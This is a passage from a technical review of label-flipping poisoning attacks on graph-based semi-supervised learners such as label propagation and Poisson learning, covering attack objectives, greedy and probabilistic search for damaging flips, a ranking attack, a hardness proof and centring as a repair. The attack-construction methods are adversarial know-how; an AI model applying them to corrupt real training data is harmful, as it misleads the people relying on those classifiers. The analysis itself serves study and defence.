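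Livne's later paper, *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), also finds label propagation weak, reporting 36% accuracy on an MNIST graph with 10 neighbours per image and one label per class. Its set-up differs from the earlier one, including in how it ties the output to the seed labels. Livne raises accuracy to 64% by penalising the cube of each difference between neighbours instead of the square, which discourages spikes more strongly.

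A user can't tell from the label rate alone whether the solution will be flat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Calder and colleagues used 20 labels per class, a label rate of 0.33%. Label propagation did well on MNIST at a lower rate, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 38.6%. Copying the label of the nearest seed on the graph gave 46.7%.

### What two flips do to the mean

Consider two classes with 25 seeds each, all of equal degree. The mean m is 0, so only the local differences decide the predictions. An attacker flips two positive labels, leaving 23 positive and 27 negative seeds, and m becomes

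(23 − 27)/50 = −0.08

Every positive node with a margin below 0.08 becomes negative, and the negative nodes stay negative. If nearly all margins are that small, two false labels out of 50 are enough to put almost the whole graph in the negative class.

This agrees with the harmonic weights. At a low label rate, each of the 50 seeds has a weight of about 1/50 at almost every node, so one flip lowers nearly every prediction by about 0.04, and two flips lower them by about 0.08.

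A simple model gives an idea of how small the margins must be. Suppose that a share λ of the walks from a node stop before mixing, all at seeds with the node's correct label, and the rest stop at a seed chosen in proportion to degree. At a positive node, the prediction is then

f = λ + (1 − λ)m

Before the attack m is 0, so the margin is λ. If the attacker flips only positive labels and doesn't touch the seeds near this node, the prediction turns negative when λ is less than −m/(1 − m):

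| Positive labels flipped, out of 25 | m | Nodes turn negative if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 3.8% |
| 2 | −0.08 | 7.4% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 16.7% |
| 10 | −0.40 | 28.6% |

Two flips therefore suffice only where at least about 93% of walks become independent of their starting node. At higher label rates, λ is larger at most nodes, and an attacker who wants to move the mean needs many more flips or has to target particular regions.

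Unequal degrees usually help the attacker. If the seeds' degrees vary by about 30% around their average, m is typically about 0.04 from 0 before any label is flipped, which is as far as one flip moves it. The attacker can push m further in the same direction. They can also flip high-degree seeds, since flipping a seed with twice the average degree moves m about twice as far.

Once nearly every node is assigned to one class, further flips in the same direction add few errors. The error rate levels off at the fraction of nodes that truly belong to the other class, which is about 50% if the two classes are equally common. To raise it further, the attacker would also have to cause errors on nodes that belong to the assigned class, and moving the mean can't do this because it pushes all nodes the same way. With ten equally common classes, the same kind of attack would level off at about 90%.

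Calder and colleagues derived the mean m to explain poor accuracy when the given labels are correct. Using it to explain successful attacks is an inference. The error of about 50% that some published attacks on label propagation reach doesn't confirm this inference, because choosing each node's class by coin toss would give the same error rate. Counting the errors in each class separately would show whether the mean is responsible. If it is, nearly all nodes in one class are wrong and nearly all nodes in the other are right, whereas coin tosses would produce errors in both.

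This count can't show whether a shift of the mean caused the errors if the attacker flipped labels in only one direction. Harmonic weights are never negative, so flipping positive labels can only lower predictions, and on any graph all the new errors fall on positive nodes. A second check is to calculate m from the poisoned labels and subtract it. If a shift of the mean caused the errors, most of them should disappear, and flipping the same number of random seeds in the same direction should do nearly as much damage as flipping a carefully chosen set.

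### Poisson learning

Subtracting m is an easy repair, called centring. In the simple model above, a node whose nearby seeds all have label y has the value λy + (1 − λ)m. After centring, this becomes

λ(y − m)

As long as both classes still have seeds, m lies strictly between −1 and +1, so subtracting it from a seed's label y doesn't change the sign. The attacker's flips change m, but the victim subtracts the new value, which cancels the shift however large it is. The victim can do this without knowing which labels are false.

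Calder and colleagues were not satisfied with this repair, because centring the output amounts to running label propagation with different labels, y_j − m instead of y_j. They asked why a user should need the wrong labels to get a better result. Their alternative, Poisson learning, stops holding seeds at fixed values. For two classes it solves

Σ_k W_ik (u_i − u_k) = y_i − ȳ at each seed, and 0 at every other node

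where ȳ is the plain average of the seed labels. The further condition Σ d_i u_i = 0, with the sum over all nodes, fixes the zero level. The sign of u_i is the prediction.

In the electrical picture, label propagation holds each seed at a fixed voltage. Poisson learning instead feeds a fixed current into the graph at each positive seed and draws a fixed current out at each negative seed. The equation has a solution only if the total current in equals the total current out, and subtracting ȳ ensures this.

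The random-walk picture also changes direction. Walkers now set out from the seeds, carry their labels with them, and leave a record at every node they visit. Once they have mixed, their visits depend only on the nodes' degrees, so from then on the record is a blind average of all the labels. Subtracting ȳ cancels this part and keeps what the walkers recorded earlier, while they were still near their seeds. The same 2020 experiments gave these average accuracies, in per cent:

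| Labels per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, label propagation | 16.1 | 28.2 | 42.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| MNIST, Poisson learning | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| FashionMNIST, label propagation | 18.4 | 32.5 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| FashionMNIST, Poisson learning | 60.8 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10, label propagation | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
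| CIFAR-10, Poisson learning | 40.7 | 46.5 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 53.8 |

FashionMNIST contains images of clothing. Poisson learning is still a standard baseline, and *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) describes it as the strongest classical one in that paper's setting.

Bungert, Calder and colleagues (2024) prove in *Convergence rates for Poisson learning to a Poisson equation with measure data* that the flat solution does not return as data accumulates. With a fixed number of seeds and ever more unlabelled points, Poisson learning converges to a limit that still depends on the labels. They call the method stable at arbitrarily low label rates, but this means stability as unlabelled data grows, not resistance to false labels. Calder and Drenska similarly distinguish between a method having a sensible limit and its predictions being correct. They prove correctness results for another graph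 method, but they assume that all seed labels are right and leave noisy labels to future work.

### What a false label still does

Poisson learning is linear in the labels, so the effect of a flip can be calculated exactly here too. Let G_ij be the value at node i when one unit of current enters at seed j and leaves through all nodes in proportion to their degrees. Let A_i be the average of G_ij over all seeds. Then

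u_i = Σ_j y_j (G_ij − A_i)

and flipping seed p changes u_i by

−2 y_p (G_ip − A_i)

In label propagation, the harmonic weight K_ip replaces the bracket and is never negative, so a flip moves every node in the same direction or not at all. The bracket, by contrast, is positive at nodes more strongly connected to p than to the average seed, which move away from p's original label, and negative at nodes less strongly connected to p, which move towards it. The degree-weighted changes always sum to zero, so no flip can shift the whole graph in one direction.

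The original six-node graph shows both effects:

| Labels | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| a flipped | −2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| b flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c flipped | 4/3 | 0 | −4/3 |

Flipping a turns u1 negative, as it does in label propagation, but u3 moves the other way. Flipping b leaves seeds of only one class, so all the currents are zero and Poisson learning can't make a prediction. The graph is too small and has too many seeds to show which method is more accurate.

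With 25 seeds per class, flipping two positive labels changes ȳ to −0.08. Each remaining positive seed then supplies a current of 1.08 instead of 1, and each negative seed draws out 0.92. The 23 positive seeds still supply as much current in total as the 27 negative seeds draw out, so the attacker gains nothing from making one class larger.

The two flips still do damage near the flipped seeds. Each flipped seed now draws out 0.92 units where it used to supply 1, and nodes that depend mainly on it will probably change class. If each of the 50 seeds determined the class of an equal share of the nodes, two flips would reverse about 4% of the predictions. Under label propagation at a very low label rate, the same two flips could put almost every node in one class.

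A cluster with a single seed remains an easy target. Suppose the cluster's seed is one of the 25 positive ones, and a bridge of weight 0.01 connects the cluster to the rest of the graph. The seed's one unit of current must all cross the bridge, so the value at the cluster's end is 1/0.01 = 100 higher than at the far end. After the attacker flips this label, ȳ is −0.04, the seed draws out 0.96 units, and the cluster's end is 96 lower than the far end. If the edges inside the cluster are strong and the rest of the graph has no gaps of similar size, the whole cluster turns negative. Its predictions have large margins before and after the attack, so checking the margins would not expose the false label.

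An attacker with a single target node can still find the smallest attack by sorting the seeds, because each flip changes u_i by a fixed amount. Centring changes the order of the seeds and can reverse the effect of a distant seed's label.

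## How does an attacker find the most damaging set of labels?

An attacker with a single target node only has to sort the seeds, but one who wants errors across the whole graph needs one set of label changes that works against thousands of nodes, and the order of the seeds differs from node to node. Liu and colleagues framed the search for that set as an optimisation problem. In their main experiments, the attacker knows the features, the seed labels, the kernel parameter γ and the true labels of the unlabelled points. Security researchers call this the white-box setting.

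For most learners, the search has two levels, because the learner must be trained on each candidate poisoned training set before the attacker can measure the damage. This applies to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest gap, and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* lists label-flipping heuristics for them from 2011 and 2012. Attacks on graph neural networks often replace the network with a linear approximation to make the search manageable, according to *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026). Label propagation needs no approximation, because its predictions are already linear in the seed labels. The attacker computes K once and can then test each label change with one multiplication.

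### One objective for several attacks

Liu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a single expression. The attacker chooses the label change δ to maximise

½ ‖ g(K(y + δ)) − t ‖²

where the double bars mean Euclidean length and t holds the values that the attacker treats as the truth. These are the true labels if the attacker has them, and otherwise the clean predictions. For regression, g leaves the values as they are, and the objective grows with the square of the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For classification, g takes the sign. A wrong prediction is then off by 2 and adds ½ · 2² = 2, so the objective is twice the number of errors. An attacker who changes features instead of labels would have to recompute K for every candidate.

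A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper doubted that this framework was as general as the paper's title claims, since it seemed to fit only one kind of algorithm. The appendix partly answers this with an attack on manifold regularisation, which fits an ordinary model to the labelled points and adds a penalty when neighbouring points get different predictions. If the model is linear, its coefficients are a fixed matrix times the seed labels, so another matrix replaces K and the rest of the attack stays the same. In a test with 500 labelled points, 3,500 unlabelled points and 4,000 points the learner had never seen, the attack worked equally well on the unlabelled and unseen points. The solvers should therefore work for any method whose output is linear in the labels.

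### Regression with estimated labels

If the attacker uses the clean predictions as the truth, so t = Ky, the seed labels drop out of the objective. The attacker then has to maximize ‖Kδ‖ while keeping ‖δ‖ within a limit d.

As mentioned earlier, the best change lies along the right singular vector that belongs to the largest singular value of K. The singular value decomposition shows why. It supplies perpendicular directions v_1, v_2, … of length 1 in the space of seed labels, and K stretches each by its own factor σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … while keeping the results perpendicular. Write δ as c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 + …. Then

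‖Kδ‖² = σ_1²c_1² + σ_2²c_2² + … ≤ σ_1²(c_1² + c_2² + …) ≤ σ_1²d²

Both inequalities become equalities when the whole change lies along v_1, so the best attacks are δ = d·v_1 and δ = −d·v_1.

In the six-node graph, σ_1 is 1.08 and v_1 is about (0.88, 0.34, 0.34). The other two factors are 0.53 and 0. The factor of 0 applies when the attacker raises the label of b and lowers the label of c by the same amount, because the two changes cancel at every node. With d = 0.5, the attacker moves the label of a by 0.44 and the labels of b and c by 0.17 each, and the change in the predictions has length 0.54.

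Since K has no negative entries, v_1 can always be chosen without entries of mixed sign. The best attack of this kind raises every label or lowers every label, which also shifts the average label. A victim who knows roughly what the average should be might notice.

### Regression with true labels

True labels make one of the two directions better than the other. Let r = Ky − t be the errors of the clean predictions. Expanding the square gives

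½‖K(y + δ) − t‖² = ½ δ'K'Kδ + r'Kδ + ½‖r‖²

The first term is the old objective, and the last is a constant. The middle term rewards changes that push predictions further in the direction of their existing errors.

Maximising this over all δ of length at most d is a trust-region problem, which means optimising a quadratic function inside a ball. Here the function curves upwards like a bowl, so its highest point in the ball is on the surface. The surface can also have a second, lower peak on the far side, where an ordinary uphill search may get stuck.

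The example graph has such a peak. Suppose that the true value at u3 is 0.3 below its prediction, that the other two predictions are exactly right, and that d = 0.5:

| Label change | a | b and c, each | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.173 |
| Along v_1, raising the labels | +0.44 | +0.17 | 0.413 |
| Along v_1, lowering the labels | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.292 |
| Lower peak | −0.50 | −0.02 | 0.307 |
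| Best possible | +0.37 | +0.23 | 0.419 |

Raising the labels does more harm than lowering them because u3 is already too high. The most damaging change also gives b and c more weight than v_1 does, because they have most of the influence over u3. But nearly all the benefit of knowing the truth comes from choosing the right sign.

Liu and colleagues' solver avoids the lower peak through its choice of starting point. They state the problem as minimising ½z'Hz + g'z over vectors z of length at most 1. For d = 1, this means H = −K'K and g = −K'r (here g is a vector, not the function in the general objective). The solver has two phases:

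1. Start at z = −0.5 g/‖g‖, halfway to the surface in the direction that lowers the linear term fastest. Take plain gradient steps, z ← z − η(Hz + g) with a small step size η, until z reaches the surface.
2. On the surface, remove the part of the gradient that points straight in or out, step along what remains, and rescale z to length 1. Repeat until z settles.

The proof that this finds the best point uses the signs of z's coordinates along the eigenvectors of H. Each coordinate of the starting point is either zero or opposite in sign to the same coordinate of g. Small gradient steps and rescaling preserve this pattern. Liu and colleagues show that the only stationary point with the right sign along the leading eigenvector is the global optimum. They also show that the first phase ends after finitely many steps, and that in the second phase the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least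 a fixed factor per step.

The proof excludes the case in which g has no component along the leading eigenvector. Liu and colleagues consider this case rare because of rounding error, and suggest adding a little noise to be safe. It always occurs when an attacker relies on estimated labels, because r = 0 makes g zero. That attacker can use the singular vector instead.

One reviewer objected that Liu and colleagues call H indefinite, a term for matrices with both positive and negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of −K'K are all zero or negative (−1.17, −0.28 and 0 in the example), so H is negative semidefinite. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, which only needs the smallest eigenvalue to be negative.

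The same reviewer's doubts about novelty are harder to dismiss, because several methods for this problem already existed. *Gradient Descent Finds the Cubic-Regularized Non-Convex Newton Step* (2016) describes a projected-gradient method by Tao and An that reaches the global optimum with restarts, a faster gradient-based method by Hazan and Koren, and a reformulation by Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan that makes the problem convex after a single eigenvector calculation. Research on simple solvers has continued since. Carmon and Duchi (2020) prove in *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization* that gradient descent reaches the global solution under mild assumptions, and *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (2022) shows that a projected-gradient method on a reformulated problem almost always reaches it.

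The attack hardly needs a special solver. H has one row per seed, at most 2,000 in these experiments, so a standard eigenvalue routine can handle it. Liu and colleagues' optimality conditions then reduce the problem to finding one unknown number.

### How much damage the regression attack did

In 2019, Liu and colleagues ran the regression attack on two public datasets, cadata and E2006. Cadata has 8,000 records of Californian house prices with 8 features each, and E2006 has 19,227 company reports with 150,360 text features. They scaled the labels to between 0 and 1 and drew the seeds at random, using 500, 1,000 or 2,000 seeds for cadata and 100, 300 or 700 for E2006.

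On cadata, a label change of length 3 raised the RMSE from 0.2 to 0.3. Liu and colleagues call the change very small compared with the length of the label vector, about 37.36. The change would be 8% of that length, but with labels between 0 and 1, the vector for 1,000 seeds has a length of at most √1000 ≈ 31.6. The comparison only makes sense for 2,000 seeds, and they don't state which run reached 0.3. With 500 seeds, the change would be at least 13% of the label length.

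Another reviewer asked whether an RMSE of 0.3 is bad. For comparison, a learner that ignores the features and always guesses the average price has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the prices, which is about 0.24 in the full public dataset after the same scaling. By that standard, the clean learner was only slightly useful, and the poisoned one was worse than always guessing the average.

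A cruder attack could use the same budget to raise all 500 labels equally, by 3/√500 ≈ 0.13 each, and every prediction would then rise by 0.13 too. If the clean errors average zero, this raises the RMSE from 0.20 to about 0.24. With 2,000 seeds, the same attack raises it only to 0.21. Most of the rise to 0.3 must therefore come from concentrating the change on influential seeds.

Liu and colleagues' attack did much more damage than three simpler ones: random noise, label changes proportional to each seed's degree, and label changes proportional to its PageRank, a measure of a node's importance based on random walks. For the last two, they used the gradient of the error to choose whether to raise or lower each label.

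An attacker may not be able to change every label, so Liu and colleagues limit both the length of δ and the number of labels it changes. With estimated labels, the task becomes sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction of large variance that uses few coordinates, and they solve it with an existing algorithm. The RMSE rises quickly as the first few labels are changed, then flattens out towards that of the unrestricted attack.

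### Why choosing flips is hard

In classification, the attacker flips labels, up to the flip budget. The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of seeds. With 50 seeds, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and a laptop can try them all. With 1,000 seeds, there are about 8 trillion sets of five and about 2 × 10⁵⁷ sets of thirty.

Liu and colleagues call the problem NP-hard but give neither a proof nor a reference for one. Liu, Huang and Yi, in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, likewise treat a multi-class version as an integer program that is difficult to solve exactly, and use a gradient heuristic instead. A large number of candidates doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since an attack on one node has just as many and can be solved by sorting.

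The claim is true, though, and a short proof uses vertex cover, a standard NP-hard problem. Given some points with lines between them, the problem is to decide whether we can choose k points so that every line has at least one chosen end. In the proof, each point becomes a seed with label +1, and we add one more seed with label −1. Each line becomes an unlabelled node, with an edge of weight 0.4 to each of the seeds for its two ends and an edge of weight 0.2 to the negative seed.

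Every unlabelled node then has the value 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. Flipping one of its end seeds lowers this value to −0.2, which reverses the prediction, while flipping the negative seed only raises the value. So k flips can reverse every prediction exactly when k points can cover every line. A fast method for finding the best flips on every graph would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, along with every other problem in NP.

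This result concerns the worst case, on a graph built for the purpose, so it doesn't show whether the graphs that people build from images or text are hard to attack. A victim can't rely on it for protection either, since the attacker only needs a set of flips that does enough damage, not the most damaging set.

### Greedy search

The simplest method makes one flip at a time:

1. Start with the clean labels.
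2. Try flipping each seed that is still unflipped, and count the errors each time.
3. Keep the flip that causes the most errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the flip budget runs out.

Each trial only requires adding twice a column of K to the current predictions or subtracting it from them. With 1,000 seeds and a budget of 30, the search takes fewer than 30,000 trials. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) already used the same loop against linear classifiers, where each trial requires retraining the classifier and measuring its error on a validation set.

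Greedy search fails when flips only work in combination, as in the earlier case of four seeds p, q, r and s with a budget of 2. It flips s first, because s is the only seed whose flip reverses anything on its own, and no second flip adds to the 4 reversals. Flipping p and q would have produced 10 reversals.

### Searching over flip probabilities

Liu and colleagues' second method, which they call probabilistic, is meant to find such combinations. It replaces the yes-or-no choice for each seed with a probability and adjusts all the probabilities together:

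1. Give each seed i a flip probability α_i. A random draw z_i is −1 (flip) with probability α_i and +1 (keep) otherwise. The new objective is the average damage over these draws, minus a penalty (λ/2)‖α‖² that keeps the probabilities from all growing large.
2. Replace the sign function with tanh, a smooth curve from −1 to +1. The sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its gradient gives no indication of which way to move.
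3. Replace each draw with a smooth version, z_i = 2/(1 + exp((log(α_i/(1 − α_i)) + Δ_i)/τ)) − 1, where Δ_i is the difference between two independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. As the temperature τ falls towards 0, z_i approaches a plain flip with probability α_i. For any τ above 0, it varies smoothly with α_i.
4. Draw many samples, average the gradient over them, and update the probabilities with a standard optimiser such as Adam.
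5. At the end, flip the seeds with the largest probabilities, as many as the budget allows.

Step 3 uses smoothing because the outcome of a coin toss isn't differentiable with respect to its probability. The formula moves the randomness into Δ_i, which doesn't depend on α_i, so the gradient can pass through to the probability.

The four-seed case is small enough to work out without the smoothing. If p, q and r each flip with probability α and s flips with probability β, the expected number of reversals is

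10(3α² − 2α³) + 4β

because the ten nodes reverse when at least two of p, q and r flip, and the other four reverse when s does. Each reversal counts 2 in the objective. With λ = 16, the optimum is α = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The two largest probabilities then belong to seeds among p, q and r, and flipping those two reverses 10 predictions. At these probabilities, exactly one of q and r flips in 48% of draws, and in those draws p decides all ten nodes. Greedy search tests p alone and never sees this.

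With λ = 8, however, the optimum is α = 0.8 and β = 1. Seed s comes first, and the final choice reverses only 4 predictions, the same as greedy search. The quality of the answer depends on a penalty that the attacker must tune. Step 5 can also select a set of labels that the optimisation never evaluated as a set.

The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the regression solver also described the classification methods as simply greedy and epsilon-greedy. An epsilon-greedy method usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally tries a random one. Liu and colleagues use that analogy to introduce their method, but it is a different algorithm, gradient ascent on a smoothed average. The reviewer also complained that the classification part has no theory, which is fair, because there is no bound on how far either solver may fall short of the best set.

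### How few flips were enough

The white-box classification results, also from 2019, come from greedy search. One dataset, mnist17, contains MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. The other, rcv1, consists of 20,242 Reuters news articles. The flip counts that brought the error to about 50% were:

| Setting | Points | Seeds | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist17, main experiment | 26,014 | not stated for this figure | 3 |
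| mnist17, comparison with rcv1 | 26,014 | 1,000 | 5 |
| rcv1 | 20,242 | 1,000 | about 30 |
| MNIST, as the abstract gives it | 50,000 | 50 | 2 |

In the main experiment, accuracy on mnist17 fell from 98.46% to 50%. Liu and colleagues tested 50, 100 and 200 seeds in that experiment, so three flips were between 1.5% and 6% of the labels. Five flips among 1,000 seeds are only 0.5%. More seeds made the learner more resistant on both datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the correct labels that reach a node from other seeds.

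Liu and colleagues don't report errors by class, so we can't tell from their results whether the 50% comes from nearly every node being assigned to one class.

Flipping random seeds, or those with the highest degree or PageRank, reduced accuracy far less. But these baselines are weaker than they need to be. The degree and PageRank attacks flip the top-ranked seeds regardless of label, so the effects of flipping a positive seed and a negative one can partly cancel. Flipping the seeds with the largest column sums within one class would be a fairer test and almost as easy to run. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the damage required a search.

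Liu and colleagues also compared greedy search with the probabilistic method on rcv1, using 1,000 seeds and budgets from 0 to 29. Greedy search got stuck at the larger budgets and did worse. Their plot shows a difference of a few percentage points, less than the abstract's "much better" suggests.

In 2022, Franci and colleagues reported a stronger attack that uses the influence of each input. Across three classification problems with 24 settings each, the average increase in the error rate was 50% larger than with the previous state of the art, and the attack ran multiple orders of magnitude faster.

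### Doubts about the mnist17 result

The two-flip case in the abstract is the most striking figure in the paper, but its setting doesn't match the experiments in the body. The body does use 50 seeds, but it lists 26,014 images for mnist17 rather than 50,000 training points. Even 26,014 is puzzling, because it is exactly twice the 13,007 images of 1 and 7 in MNIST's training set, and all of MNIST has only about 15,000 images of those digits.

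It is also unclear how the features were scaled, which determines what kind of graph the attack ran on. If each of the 780 pixel features has variance 1 after scaling, two random images have a squared distance of about 1,560. At γ = 0.6 their edge then has weight exp(−936), which rounds to zero in double precision. On such a graph only the closest neighbours count, and label propagation could be fragile because single seeds could determine the labels of whole regions. A scaling that gave smaller distances would connect every image to many others, and label propagation could then be fragile because nearly all nodes might share one value.

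NeurIPS 2019 published the work after accepting it subject to corrections. The meta-reviewer asked for better writing and a clearer motivation, and noted that the paper lacked countermeasures and a thorough comparison with earlier results on the stability of these methods.

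## How much must the attacker know?

In 2019, Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who lacked part of the white-box knowledge assumed so far. One didn't know the true labels of the unlabelled points, and another used the wrong kernel parameter γ. Neither limitation weakened the attack much.

### Estimated labels in place of true ones

On the two classification datasets, mnist17 and rcv1, an attacker who treated the clean predictions as the true labels chose the same flips as one who knew the true labels, except on rcv1 with a budget of one flip. On the regression datasets, cadata and E2006, using predictions instead of true values weakened the attack only slightly.

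Counting errors explains the classification result. With two classes, a node is wrong after the attack if it was right and its prediction changed, or it was wrong and its prediction stayed the same. The number of errors therefore differs from the number of changed predictions by at most e, the number of errors on clean data. So the set of flips that changes the most predictions causes at most 2e fewer errors than the most damaging set. On mnist17, e was 1.54% of the nodes, so an attacker who could find the best flips for the estimated labels would lose at most about 3 of the roughly 50 percentage points that the attack achieves.

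Greedy search doesn't always find the best set, but at each step it compares seeds by almost the same count in both cases. The exception on rcv1 also makes sense, because a single flip changes fewer predictions there, so a few clean errors can alter the ranking. Liu and colleagues conclude that hiding the true labels cannot protect the learner. The argument supports this conclusion when the learner is accurate, but with a clean error rate of 20%, the possible loss would be 40 points and the bound would guarantee very little.

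Regression needs a different explanation, because the clean predictions on cadata were already poor. An attacker with estimated labels omits only the term of the objective that multiplies each prediction's shift by its original error. The best such attack shifts all predictions in the same direction, so most of these products cancel if the original errors are about as often positive as negative. The attacker loses more when the errors mostly have the same sign, because then it matters whether the labels go up or down.

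### A kernel width wrong by a factor of 8

In the other test, on cadata, the victim used the γ that worked best in validation, and the attacker calculated K with a γ eight times smaller. The RMSE after the attack was 0.218, compared with 0.223 when the attacker used the victim's γ.

This loss is smaller than one might expect, but the comparison understates it. If the clean RMSE in this run was about 0.20, as in the main experiment, the attack added 0.023 with the right γ and 0.018 with the wrong one, so using the wrong γ reduced the damage by about a fifth.

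Dividing γ by 8 replaces each Gaussian weight w by w^(1/8), which makes the weights of strong and weak edges more similar. On the six-node graph, leaving out the missing edges, seed a's edge would look to the attacker 1.09 times as heavy as the others instead of twice as heavy. The attacker would change the labels of a, b and c in the proportions (0.79, 0.44, 0.44) instead of (0.88, 0.34, 0.34). On the true graph, this moves the predictions by 1.07 times the length of the label change, and the best possible factor is 1.08.

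The loss is so small because the attacker's direction is close to the one that maximizes the squared shift. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the squared shift is at least cos²θ times its maximum. In the example, θ is about 10 degrees, so the attacker keeps at least 97% of the maximum.

If the attacker's γ is far too small, the attack is crude but still usable. As γ approaches 0, all edges get the same weight and every seed looks equally influential, so the attacker is left with raising or lowering all labels equally. A γ that is far too large is riskier, since the attacker may spend the budget on seeds that dominate only in the attacker's version of the graph. Liu and colleagues also advise erring on the small side, because a large γ isolates the nodes and makes it harder for label changes to spread.

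The attacker in this test still knew every feature and every seed label. The test also covered only regression, where the attacker can spread a change over many labels. In classification, an attacker with a budget of five flips could use one on the wrong seed because of a wrong γ, and the cadata result doesn't measure how much that would weaken the attack.

### Major influence range

Franci and colleagues assume the attacker knows even less. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's algorithm, so the attack can't rely on K. It uses only direct influence, the weight of the edge between a seed and an unlabelled node, and ignores influence that passes through other unlabelled nodes.

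Direct influence roughly predicts each node's label by a vote of the seeds, weighted by edge weight. A seed's major influence range (MIR) is the set of unlabelled nodes where that seed's direct influence decides the vote. The attacker ranks the seeds by the number of nodes in their MIR and flips labels from the top of the ranking until the flip budget runs out.

On the six-node graph, seed a has an edge only to u1, so MIR counts one node for it. But flipping a's label reverses all three predictions, because the label also reaches u2 and u3 through u1. The gap can be arbitrarily large. If we attach 1,000 extra nodes to u1, as in the earlier example, MIR still counts one node for a, while the flip reverses 1,003 predictions.

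MIR can also miss sets of seeds that work only together, even when all influence is direct. In the earlier example, it counts four nodes for s and none for p, q or r, so it does no better than greedy search.

In return, the attacker gains speed. The number of steps MIR takes grows roughly with the square of the number of points, (l + u)², where l is the number of seeds and u the number of unlabelled points. For 13,007 images, this is about 170 million. Woolam and Upadhyay, who wrote the label propagation code in the Python library scikit-learn, estimate that the number of steps in the algorithm itself grows with about the cube of the number of points, which is some 2 trillion here.

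This explains much of MIR's advantage in running time over the solvers of Liu and colleagues. But most of greedy search's running time goes to calculating K. Once an attacker has K, greedy search with 650 seeds and 32 flips takes about 260 million additions, hardly more than MIR. MIR's speed therefore matters most to an attacker who has to rerun the learner for every candidate, or whose dataset is too large for K to fit in memory.

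If the kernel is very narrow, the attacker doesn't need to know γ. The nearest seed outweighs all the others combined at almost every node, so a seed's MIR is the set of points closer to it than to any other seed, which the attacker can find from distances alone. If the kernel is wide and there are many seeds, no single seed decides the vote at many nodes, so MIR is of little use to the attacker.

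### What the ranking attack achieved

Franci and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, CIFAR photographs and rcv1 news articles. *Adversarial attack against label propagation*, Franci's notes to the published code, lists label rates of 5%, 15% and 25%, with the attacker flipping 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the seed labels. With two learners, label propagation and label spreading, this makes 24 settings per dataset.

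They first checked whether MIR identifies the right seeds. They flipped each seed label on its own, ran the learner, and compared the drop in accuracy with the seed's MIR. The two agreed closely, which is surprising because MIR leaves out all indirect influence.

On MNIST with 5% of the images labelled, the ranking attack on label propagation gave an error rate of 16% when it flipped 5% of the seed labels and 44% when it flipped 20%. With 13,007 images, there are about 650 seeds, so the attack flipped about 32 and 130 labels. If every seed determined the labels of the same number of images, flipping 20% of the seeds would give an error rate of about 20%, less than half of what the ranking attack achieved.

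In some rcv1 settings, however, the probabilistic solver of Liu and colleagues did more harm than MIR, perhaps because it can find seeds that work only in combination. Rcv1 is also the dataset on which Liu and colleagues found that greedy search underperformed, so combinations may matter more there than on MNIST.

Franci and colleagues trained two kinds of supervised classifiers on the learner's output: random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees) and small neural networks. The damage carried over to both. This is unsurprising, because a flipped seed gives a whole neighbourhood of similar points the same wrong label rather than scattering errors at random, and a classifier can't distinguish this from a real pattern in the data.

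### Two very different results on the same digits

Both papers attack label propagation on handwritten 1s and 7s, and both run greedy search. Their results are hard to reconcile:

| | Liu and colleagues | Franci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 26,014 | 13,007 |
| Seeds | 1,000 | about 650 |
| γ | 0.6 | 20 |
| How the learner finds the predictions | exact formula | repeated averaging |
| Flips | 5 (0.5% of seeds) | about 32 (5% of seeds) |
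| Error after greedy search | about 50% | 3% |
| Error after MIR | not tested | 16% |

Oddly, the greedy figure in the right-hand column stays the same at every budget, so four times as many flips caused no further errors.

We can measure the disagreement by the share of total influence (the sum of all column sums of K) that the flipped seeds must have had. If nearly all clean margins are close to 1, meaning that the seeds near each node agree, reversing a prediction takes about half the weight at that node. To reverse half of the 25,014 unlabelled images, the five flipped seeds in Liu and colleagues' experiment must have had about a quarter of all the influence in the graph, 50 times their even share (the share they would have if all seeds were equally influential). The 32 seeds chosen by MIR must have had about 8%, or 1.6 times their even share.

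Either five seeds in a thousand had extraordinary influence or the margins were tiny. The kernel, the scaling and each learner's stopping rule could all have contributed.

#### Kernel width and scaling

The two values of γ can't be compared directly because their effect depends on how each team scaled the pixels. Multiplying every feature by 10 has the same effect on the weights as multiplying γ by 100, so γ = 20 could give a narrower or wider kernel than γ = 0.6.

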